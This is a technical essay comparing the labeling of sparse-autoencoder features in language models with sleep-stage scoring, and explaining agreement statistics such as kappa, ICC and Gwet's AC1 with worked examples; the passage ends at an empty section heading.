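# Making labels of AI model features reliable: lessons from sleep scoring

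## Two labeling tasks: model features and sleep stages

Feature labeling is part of interpretability, the study of how a trained AI model produces its output. Researchers split the model's internal activity into many components, called features, and give each a short plain-language description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Sleep scoring is a much older labeling task. A technician reviews an overnight recording of a sleeper's brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, and assigns each half-minute one of five stages. In both tasks, a label may not fit its signal cleanly, and other people then rely on the label without going back to the signal. Sleep laboratories have followed shared written rules since 1968, but feature labeling has no common manual, and language models write most of the labels.

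### How a feature gets its label

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Most positions in the list, called neurons, are active in several unrelated kinds of text, so a single neuron usually doesn't stand for one thing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, worked from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular mixture of neurons. The space can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions, because they only need to be almost at right angles to one another.

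To find the directions they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The second tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. Training reduces the sum of the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and a penalty that grows with the total feature activation. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, yet on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning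 they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

An SAE produces directions and numbers but no labels, and nobody can read through millions of features by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated method for labeling neurons. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then scored its own labels. Most scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a similar open-source pipeline for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). To illustrate how it works, suppose that feature 4127 is active on words for lateness.

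The pipeline starts with a collection of texts. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. For feature 4127, the record would contain passages about delayed trains, overdue library books and belated birthday cards. Some features provide few examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 30% were active at most 200 times in the whole sample.

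A language model called the explainer then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70b and gave it forty excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. The choice of excerpts strongly affects the label. If the strongest activations of feature 4127 all come from railway announcements, an explainer that gets only those will write "train delays", which is specific but leaves out the library books. Excerpts from the whole range of strengths might produce "words indicating that something happens later than expected", or they might produce "expressions of time", which is too broad. Both failures occurred with real features. The real labels range from "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" to one that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or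 concepts", which covers almost every noun.

Finally, a judge model, which may be the same language model, receives the label with new texts and predicts where the feature is active. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity. In detection, the judge model decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. The right answer is yes for "My library book is three weeks overdue" and no for "The bakery opens at six". In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judge model decides whether they are the active ones. The right answer is yes if "overdue" is marked and no if "library" is marked. Simulation is harder because the judge model must predict the feature's strength on every token, close to zero for "library" and high for "overdue".

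van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, express detection and fuzzing as the area under a curve (AUC), which amounts to the probability that the judge model ranks a random active case above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For simulation they take the correlation between predicted and real strengths, where 0 is chance.

A label can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose feature 4127 is active on "late" in "the train is late" but not in "late afternoon". The label "the word 'late'" would often pass fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in the active texts, but it would fail detection whenever an inactive text contained the word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. They also found simulation at least five times as expensive as either fuzzing or detection.

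Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, dropped the label. In their intruder detection test, a person or a model sees four excerpts that activate the feature and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four active excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and the intruder has marks on random tokens so that the marks alone do not give it away. The test uses no explainer, so a poor explainer cannot lower the score. Whoever finds the intruder has grasped some pattern in the other four excerpts, but the test does not record what that pattern was.

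### How a night of sleep gets its stages

A full sleep study, or polysomnography, records breathing, heartbeat, blood oxygen and other signals. Gaiduk, Serrano Alarcón and colleagues (2023) explain in *Current status and prospects of automatic sleep stages scoring* that staging depends mainly on three signals: the electroencephalogram (EEG) for brain activity, the electrooculogram for eye movements, and the electromyogram for muscle tone, which technicians measure at the chin. The scorer divides the recording into 30-second epochs, or 960 for an eight-hour night, and gives each epoch exactly one stage. Hardarson, Popov and colleagues (2026) write in *Staging by the Book* that scoring one night takes between one and three hours.

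*Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* (Horie, Ota and colleagues, 2022) lists a dozen characteristic waves and movements that scorers look for. This section needs only one for each stage.

| Stage | State | Identifying sign |
|---|---|---|
| W | Wake | Alpha rhythm, a regular wave of 8–13 Hz, over more than half of the epoch |
| N1 | Lightest non-REM sleep | Weak, mixed waves of about 4–7 Hz in place of the alpha rhythm |
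| N2 | Middle non-REM sleep | A sleep spindle, a burst of 11–16 Hz lasting at least half a second |
| N3 | Deepest non-REM sleep | Large slow waves over at least a fifth of the epoch |
| R | REM sleep | Rapid eye movements while the chin muscle is slack |

Many epochs contain none of these signs, or contain signs of two stages. Under the rules, the scorer uses the preceding epochs to score an epoch with no signs, and chooses the dominant stage when signs are mixed. Some rules are more specific. For example, a spindle in the first half of an epoch makes that epoch N2, but one in the second half counts toward the next epoch.

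Sleep scoring divides a continuous process into discrete stages. According to *Sleep Stage Scoring* (2023), a chapter in an atlas of sleep medicine, the stages are best thought of as a gradual transition, and the rules exist to make scoring uniform across laboratories. For example, an epoch counts as N3 only if slow waves of at least 75 microvolts occupy at least a fifth of it, a criterion that *Slow wave synchronization and sleep state transitions* describes as "somewhat arbitrary".

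The stages have changed over time. Loomis and colleagues sorted sleep into five stages, A to E, in 1937, before anyone had described REM sleep. Allan Rechtschaffen and Anthony Kales edited the standard manual in 1968 because, according to *Analysis of Multichannel EEG Patterns During Human Sleep*, individual readings of the EEG were not very reliable. Kales, Kales and Kales (2023) recall in *The family business* that the two editors convened a panel of experts to agree on a method. The panel settled on wakefulness, four numbered stages of non-REM sleep, and REM sleep, scored in 30-second epochs. Scorers could also mark an epoch as "movement time" if the sleeper's movements made it unreadable.

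In 2007 the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) replaced the manual, which had lasted almost forty years. Sleep Review's *Sleep scoring playing by the new rules* describes more than two years of evidence review with over 60 contributors before the change. The reviewers of the staging rules found no evidence for dividing slow-wave sleep in two, so they merged stages 3 and 4 into N3. They also abolished the movement time category. Their summary, *The visual scoring of sleep in adults* (2007), called for studies of the new rules' reliability, which was not yet known. The AASM has kept revising its own manual. It released Version 3 in February 2023 and gave its accredited facilities until the end of that December to adopt it (AASM, 2023).

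### Writing, applying and rating a label

Studies of feature labels often merge three tasks: writing a label, applying it to a new text to decide whether it fits, and rating how good it is. The explainer writes labels, and a judge model doing detection applies them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Opus compared labels with the texts that activated the feature and rated them from 0, for an irrelevant label, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the text. Paulo and colleagues had people do much the same on a scale from 1 to 4.

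A label score measures these acts together. If feature 4127 scores 0.6 on detection, the explainer may have written a bad label, the judge model may have applied a good label badly, or the feature may have no pattern that a sentence could capture.

Staging an epoch means applying an existing label. The scorer decides whether a thirty-second recording meets the manual's definition of a stage such as N2, without judging whether the stage is a sensible category. The nearest equivalent in feature work is detection with a fixed label, done independently by several people or judge models. Committees wrote the sleep stage labels in 1968 and again in 2007, and the decision to merge stages 3 and 4 came from rating those two labels and finding the distinction unjustified. Agreement figures from sleep laboratories therefore bear on how consistently raters can apply a label, not on how often two explainers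 would write the same one.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. One measure of it is the share of epochs that two technicians assign to the same sleep stage when they score the same night independently. *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep* reports 83% for experienced technicians.

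Validity is how far a measurement captures what its users want it to capture. Suppose a researcher reads the label "words for lateness" as a claim that the model uses this part of its activity to represent lateness. The label might get the same high score every time and still be wrong in this sense. Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested this kind of claim for GPT-4's labels of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They observed whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that referred to the concept in its label, and intervened on the neuron to test whether it played a causal part in how the model handled the concept. Even for the most confident labels, they found little causal effect.

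Validity also depends on reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only the reliability of label scores and treated it as a precondition for any claim of validity. That seems right, because if a score changes with every random draw of texts, it is hard to say which property of the feature it measures. They found that choices in the pipeline, such as which texts are drawn, affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

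### Where the comparison is weak

Sleep scorers choose from five stages, so it is easy to tell whether two of them agree. An explainer can describe a feature in any words, so someone has to decide whether two labels mean the same thing before counting agreements. For example, "words for lateness" and "delays and missed deadlines" may describe the same feature, or they may differ on the very texts that matter. Features also require far more definitions. One manual defines the five stages for every adult sleeper, while each of several million features needs its own definition, and hundreds of features can be active on a single token.

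The two tasks also differ in how experienced their raters are. Sleep medicine has thousands of trained scorers and a way to test them. Under the AASM's *General Instructions* for its scorer-testing program, a participant stages 200 epochs from one recording and submits them for grading. Anyone who has scored for a year has seen N2 many thousands of times. Model features have almost no trained raters (Paulo and Belrose did the human part of their intruder test themselves), and it isn't obvious how raters would gain experience, because nearly every feature is a new category.

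Unlike sleep scorers, people who label features can intervene on what they are labeling, by holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs and watching how the output changes. A scorer with a finished recording can't add spindles to see whether the sleeper enters N2. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum led the model to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on errors in computer code. Forcing it up made the model produce an error message for correct code, and forcing it down made the model respond to faulty code with the result the code would have produced without the error. These features were hand-picked, so the experiments show that such a test is possible, but not how often a label would pass it.

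Intervention can also reveal labels that the usual pipeline misses. Paulo and colleagues found no simple way to describe one feature by the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. When they raised its activation, the model produced words associated with reputation. Among the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain by their effect on the output.

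## Measuring agreement beyond chance

The 83% figure for experienced sleep technicians is a percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. Percent agreement is easy to misread because two raters will agree on some items even if one of them isn't paying attention. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of course notes from 2008, illustrates this with invented answers from three observers about 100 subjects. Observer A agrees with B on 80 subjects, and also with C on 80. But C answers "no" for everyone, and matches A only because A answers "no" 80 times.

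### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, κ (kappa), that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they answered independently and each kept the same overall mix of answers. If one rater answers yes to a share $a$ of the items and the other to a share $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Observers A and B each answer yes 20% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 and κ is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. For A and C, $p_e$ is 0.80, the same as $p_o$, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative κ.

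Cohen's κ suits two raters who each put every item into one of a few unordered categories, as when two technicians stage the same night or two judge models apply one label to the same texts. For $n$ items its approximate standard error is

$$SE(\kappa) = \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n(1-p_e)^2}}$$

The approximation is reasonable when the numbers of agreements and disagreements are both above about five. The University of York notes apply it to 94 schoolchildren who answered "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" twice, once on paper and once in an interview. Their answers matched 91.5% of the time, $p_e$ was 0.572 and κ was 0.80. The standard error was 0.067, which gives a 95% interval for κ from 0.67 to 0.93. The formula assumes that items are independent, but neighboring epochs from one night are related, so the interval is probably too narrow for sleep data.

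### More raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to any number of raters in 1971. Fleiss' κ has the same form, but $p_o$ is now the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items. If $r$ raters judge each item and $r_{ik}$ of them put item $i$ in category $k$, then

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$$

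where $\pi_k$ is the share of all ratings that went to category $k$. When eight of ten scorers stage an epoch as N2 and two as N1, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, so that epoch contributes 0.64. Fleiss' κ suits unordered categories and a panel that rates every item. It pools the raters' habits in $p_e$, whereas Cohen's version keeps them separate.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

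$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered categories, it is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they differ, and for an ordered scale it grows with the gap between them. Alpha also allows missing ratings, so it is the natural choice when each person labels only some of the items or a judge model sometimes returns an unusable answer. For complete yes/no data, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' κ. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that the two differ only by a small-sample correction that approaches zero as the number of ratings grows.

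Two raters on an ordered scale can use weighted κ, which counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. The scale from 0 to 3 on which Claude 3 Opus rated labels is of this kind. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater put in category $i$ and the other in $j$, $p_{e,ij}$ is the share expected by chance and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,p_{e,ij}}$$

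The choice of penalties can change κ substantially. In one of the University of York examples, a doctor and a health visitor rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Unweighted κ was 0.13. It was 0.23 when the penalty was the number of steps between the two ratings, and 0.35 when the penalty was the square of that number. Researchers should therefore fix the penalties before they see the data, and report them. Merging categories also changes κ. In this example, merging the four grades into two raised it from 0.13 to 0.31. For the same reason, a κ from the 1968 sleep manual, which separates stages 3 and 4, isn't directly comparable with one from the current manual, which merges them.

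### Numerical scores, and why correlation is not agreement

For numerical ratings the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the items:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares between-item variance, which is how much the items differ from one another, with within-item variance, which is how much ratings of a single item differ. It suits label scores, such as a detection AUC computed several times for each label. Some versions of the ICC count consistent differences in how high the raters score as within-item variance and others don't, so a study has to name the version it used.

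Tinsley and Weiss (1975) show how much this choice matters with a made-up example in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, where three judges rate the empathy of ten counselors on a nine-point scale. The second judge always scores two points above the first, and the third two points above the second. The ordinary correlation between any two judges is therefore 1, although no two ever give a counselor the same rating. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1.00 if these constant differences between judges don't count as error and 0.18 if they do.

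Correlation is enough when only the ranking matters, for instance to find the hundred best labels in a dictionary. When a fixed cutoff decides which labels to trust, the scores themselves must also agree, because a lenient judge model and a strict one would pass different labels even if they ranked them identically. The simulation score is itself a correlation, so a judge model that predicted exactly half the real strength on every token would still score 1.

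Tinsley and Weiss also give the reverse case, in which judges agree closely but the ICC is low. Their judges rate nearly all the counselors 4 or 5. Because the counselors differ so little, small discrepancies between judges make up most of the variance. κ can also be low despite close agreement when nearly every item belongs to one category.

### The same raters on rare and common cases

Suppose two raters apply a label to a collection of texts. Each says yes to 70% of the texts that fit the label and no to 99% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. If 1% of the texts fit the label, both raters say yes to 0.5% of the texts (0.01 × 0.7² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0050) and both say no to 97.1% (0.01 × 0.3² + 0.99 × 0.99² = 0.9712), so they agree on 97.6%.

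Each rater answers yes to 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0169 of the texts, so the chance term is 0.0169² + 0.9831² = 0.9668. κ is therefore 0.0094/0.0332, or about 0.28. The same calculation gives quite different results when half the texts are true cases.

| | 1% true cases | 50% true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| Both answer no | 97.1% | 53.5% |
| They disagree | 2.4% | 22.0% |
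| Observed agreement, $p_o$ | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Chance agreement, $p_e$ | 0.967 | 0.542 |
| κ | 0.28 | 0.52 |

Percent agreement falls by almost 20 points while κ nearly doubles. The raters have not changed, but the mix of texts they mark yes has. In 10,000 texts with 100 true cases, each rater marks 70 of the true cases and raises 99 false alarms, only one of which the two raters share. With 5,000 true cases, each marks 3,500 of them and raises 50 false alarms. A yes from one of these raters is therefore right 41% of the time in the first collection and 99% of the time in the second. The lower κ reflects this difference and does not mean that the raters are careless.

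A simpler model makes the dependence explicit. If each rater is right with probability $q$ on every text, whether or not it is a true case, and a share $p$ of the texts are true cases, the formula in the University of York notes reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + \dfrac{q(1-q)}{(1-2q)^2}}$$

Two raters who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of texts, whatever the share $p$ of true cases. But their κ is 0.81 when half the texts are true cases and 0.14 when 1% are.

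Many features are much rarer than that. The rarest ones that Paulo and colleagues studied activated at most 200 times in their whole sample, so they would be active in at most 200 of its 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens. On a random sample of these excerpts, the two raters in the first example would agree 98% of the time and have a κ of about 0.03.

κ is also very imprecise when true cases are rare and texts are sampled at random. With 1,000 texts, of which 1% are true cases, the standard error is 0.145 and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.57. If the 1,000 texts are split evenly, the interval is 0.46 to 0.58. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 8,400 texts when 1% are true cases and 330 when the split is even. This is a good reason to add active texts to the sample, but doing so raises κ above its value for ordinary text. A feature label's κ therefore means little without the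 share of active texts in the sample, and two labels' κ values are comparable only if their shares were similar.

### Breathing events in sleep recordings

Sleep technicians also mark pauses in breathing (apneas) and spells of shallow breathing (hypopneas), which occupy a small part of the night. Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues had ten experts from seven sleep centers score the same 50 recordings, and compared their marks second by second (*Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, 2024). Any two scorers agreed on about 94% of the seconds on average, but Fleiss' κ was 0.32.

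| What counts as an event | Observed agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Any breathing event | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Hypopnea | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Obstructive apnea (blocked airway) | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Central apnea (no effort to breathe) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Mixed apnea | 1.00 | 0.05 |

For mixed apneas, percent agreement rounds to 100% and κ is close to zero. The figures for any breathing event imply that the scorers marked roughly 5% of the seconds, and that when one scorer marked a given second, another scorer also marked it only about 35% of the time.

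The low κ reflects real disagreement among the scorers. Pitkänen and colleagues grouped the marks into 5,307 clusters, each a stretch of time in which at least one scorer had marked an event. At least half of the scorers had marked something in only 40% of the clusters. The second-by-second comparison is strict, since two marks for the same event count as partly disagreeing if one ends later, but the scorers mostly differed on whether there was an event at all. They had started from the same automatic analysis and corrected it, which if anything should have made their marks more alike.

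The same study shows why one statistic isn't enough. Doctors grade sleep apnea by the number of events per hour. The ICC for that number was 0.93, because the participants differed so widely that the scorers were almost bound to rank them similarly. But only 34% of the participants got the same severity grade from all ten scorers. The grades change at 5, 15 and 30 events per hour, and 22% of the counts lay within one event of a cutoff.

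### The dispute over κ for rare categories

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of κ in 1990. The first, seen in the breathing data, is that κ can be low even though raters agree on nearly everything, because one category dominates. The second is that, for the same level of agreement, κ can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they answer yes. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items, and the first answers yes to 60 items and the second to 70. Their κ is 0.13. If the second rater answers yes to only 30 items and they still agree on 60, κ rises to 0.26.

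Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers the chance term to be at fault. His example has 125 subjects. Both raters answer yes for 118 of them and disagree on the other seven, so they agree on 94.4%, yet the two-rater version of Fleiss' κ is −0.03. In Gwet's model, a rater who knows the answer gives it, and a rater who doesn't know tosses a coin. Agreement by chance can then happen only on items where someone guessed, and κ overcorrects by treating every answer as a possible guess. He estimates the share of guessed items from how evenly the raters use the two answers. If $\pi$ is the average share of yes answers, this leads to a coefficient he calls AC1:

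$$AC1 = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the 125 subjects, AC1 is 0.94. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, compares the two measures on personality disorder diagnoses. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases of schizoid personality disorder, and their κ ranged from 0.565 to 1 and their AC1 from 0.757 to 1. Gwet and his co-authors preferred AC1 because it was closer to percent agreement.

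Staying close to percent agreement is an odd reason to prefer AC1, since its purpose is to correct percent agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which AC1 uses for chance agreement, is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. This rate falls as one answer becomes dominant, so for a fixed percent agreement AC1 rises as agreement by luck becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each answer yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. κ is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Gwet also argued that AC1 has less bias than κ, but he measured bias against a true value he had defined within his own model.

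For a rare feature, present in 1% of texts, the two raters in the worked example have an AC1 of 0.975. Two judge models that ignored the texts and answered yes at random, as often as the raters do, would get 0.966. κ separates the two pairs much better: it is 0.28 for the raters and 0 for the random models. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than κ from sample to sample, but that stability is less useful when AC1 stays near 1 whether or not the raters read the texts.

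κ has a defense in the point about similar counselors. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets Gwet's objection against the view of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that any measure has trouble reaching high reliability in a very homogeneous population. On this view a low κ is a correct report that the raters couldn't tell the few unusual items from the rest, or that the sample had too few of them to find out.

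Recent AI studies often encounter such samples and use AC1. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports κ as 0.00 for two attributes, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), κ fell to 0.000 on sets where one annotator gave the same answer every time. κ is always zero in such cases, unless the other annotator also gives only that answer, which makes κ 0/0 and therefore undefined. Both studies treat the high AC1 as evidence of good agreement. A more cautious reading is that the raters agreed on the common answer, but these samples could not test whether they would agree on the rare one.

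Reporting agreement separately for each category avoids much of the dispute. Positive agreement is the chance that, when one rater answers yes, the other does too, and negative agreement is the same for no. If both answer yes on $A$ items, both answer no on $D$, and they disagree on $B$, then

$$P_{pos} = \frac{2A}{2A + B}, \qquad P_{neg} = \frac{2D}{2D + B}$$

In Gwet's example, positive agreement is 0.97 and negative agreement is 0. The raters disagreed on all seven subjects for which either answered no, so a coefficient near zero seems less paradoxical. For the two raters in the worked example, positive agreement is 0.30 when true cases are rare and 0.69 when they are common. It also depends on the mix of texts, then, but it is easier to interpret.

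Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also recommend checking positive and negative agreement. In their example, people who disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck still agree that it doesn't show a horse, and each further animal on the checklist raises their percent agreement. Joint "no" answers can be worth counting if the raters really considered each item, as when two engineers check an aircraft for a list of defects and find none. When one Fleiss-type κ covers many yes/no labels, each label's weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of yes answers. A label that applies to 1% of texts then counts about one twenty-fifth as much as one that applies to half, so poor agreement on rare features can have little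 effect on the pooled κ. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also recommends checking κ for each category.

### Words for values of κ

Many papers describe κ values in words, using the scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

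The worked example shows the trouble with these words, because the same two raters are "fair" on one collection of texts and "moderate" on the other. If the researcher switches to AC1, they become "almost perfect" on the rare cases, which is one reason Vach and Gerke object to using the scale with AC1. The words also don't reflect how the ratings will be used. A κ of 0.6 might be high enough for estimating how many features in a dictionary concern time, but far too low for deciding whether one feature is a reliable sign of deception.

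### Comparing labels written in free text

Every statistic in this section needs a fixed set of categories or a numerical scale, and free-text labels have neither. Computing $p_e$ requires a list of possible labels. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any distance, including one based on sentence similarity, but the result then depends on how similarity is measured. Even if the measure rates "words for lateness" and "delays and missed deadlines" as very similar, it doesn't show whether both labels cover a belated birthday card.

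*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in car advertisements, where sellers describe the same piece of equipment in many ways. Annotators first marked the words that named a piece of equipment. κ did not apply to this task because there is no definite set of non-mentions to count as joint "no" answers, so the researchers used an overlap measure instead. They could use κ for the next task, in which annotators linked each mention to entries in a list of about 16 candidates. Two annotators made identical choices in 52.5% of comparisons, and κ was 0.64, which the paper calls "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. In 22% of comparisons the two annotators' choices had nothing in common, mostly because one had made links that the other had left out.

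The same kind of conversion works for labels of model features. In a matching task, a person reads one explainer's label for a feature and tries to pick a second explainer's label for the same feature from among that explainer's labels for several features. With five options, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so 60% correct gives a chance-corrected value of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The result depends heavily on the wrong options. For example, "words for lateness" is easy to match when the other labels are about bridges and cooking, but much harder when one of them is "expressions of time".

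An application task comes closer to how people use labels. Raters judge whether each label fits each text, and κ compares the yes-or-no answers for the two labels. A low κ may mean that the labels differ or that the raters are inconsistent, so at least two raters should also apply the same label to measure how much they disagree when the wording is identical. The choice of texts also matters. On random web pages, nearly every answer would be no for both labels, and only texts near the boundary, such as the birthday card, can show whether the labels mean the same thing.

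## How far people agree about features

Few interpretability studies have had two people judge the same features independently, and even fewer have published how often they agreed. Some studies asked people to look for a pattern, while others asked them to apply, rate or write a label. Two people can agree well on one of these tasks and poorly on another.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

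The intruder test comes closest to measuring whether people see any pattern at all, because it involves no label. Paulo and Belrose adapted it from a 2009 test by Chang and colleagues, in which people picked the word that didn't belong to a topic. They ran it on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, taking about 14 from each of four layers. A person typically judged 10 to 20 sets of five texts per feature. People remember earlier sets, whereas a model can start fresh each time, so the researchers shuffled the features to keep sets for the same feature apart.

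People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Corrected for chance, their score was 0.56. Accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

Accuracy also depended on how strongly the texts activated the feature. With texts from the top of the activation range, people were right 78% of the time, a corrected value of 0.73. Weak activations were harder to interpret, but accuracy was still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% throughout the range.

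In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. If a feature had one meaning and were either on or off, nobody could pick out that text more than 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70b, standing in for a person, found a weak text among four of the strongest 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong text among four weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing, presumably because the strong text looked like the clearest example and one of the weak ones looked odd. So for many features, strong and weak activations look different. Two people who study different parts of the range could reasonably describe the same feature differently, and a study that uses only the strongest activations will probably overstate how well people agree.

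Paulo and Belrose also compared two people on 40 features. Their accuracies for each feature correlated at 0.87, which is encouraging, but each person saw only three to five sets per feature. With four sets, a person's accuracy on a feature can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and its standard error is 24 percentage points if they would be right 65% of the time in the long run.

That much noise should have lowered the correlation. A rough calculation from the spread of accuracies among the 56 features suggests that the results of two people who judged separately drawn sets would correlate at only about 0.6. The most likely explanation for the higher figure is that both people judged the same sets, so easy sets raised both their results and hard sets lowered both. If so, the 0.87 partly reflects the particular texts and not only the features.

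The figure also compares people's accuracies rather than their individual answers. Two people who are each right 60% of the time on a feature may be wrong on different sets. The share of sets on which both picked the same text would be closer to what sleep laboratories report and easy to compute from the same data.

The study also correlated people's accuracy with that of five language models, this time on all 56 features. Each value in the table is the correlation across features between two raters' accuracies.

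| | Human | Llama 3.1 70b | Llama 3.1 8b | QwQ 32b | Gemini Flash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 | 0.58 | | | |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.63 | | |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Apart from the smallest model, which found the intruder only 27% of the time, the models' accuracies correlate slightly better with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with people's (0.77 to 0.84). The models judged 100 sets per feature, so their accuracies are less noisy than the human ones, which could explain most of the gap. The gap therefore does not show that models see patterns people miss, and people were usually more accurate than Claude. On the smaller set of 40 features, Claude's accuracies correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, but with so few features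 the 95% intervals overlap (0.75 to 0.92 and 0.48 to 0.82).

Human accuracy correlated less closely with the scores of written labels, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. A feature whose pattern people can see may therefore still get a poor label score.

The two researchers did all the human judging themselves. They knew how SAE features tend to behave, and people without that experience might do worse or agree less.

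### Applying a label

There is little evidence on how people apply labels, the task most like staging an epoch. In a user study for *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method for SAEs, three annotators did the work of both the explainer and the judge model for 30 features of Gemma-2-2B. Each made 450 predictions about whether a feature was active. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the label scores from people and from the model correlated at 0.74.

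The match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the texts were active. The study also compared the people with GPT-5-mini, not with one another. If all three annotators judged the same texts under the same labels, their answers would give a κ that could be compared directly with those from sleep laboratories.

### Rating a label

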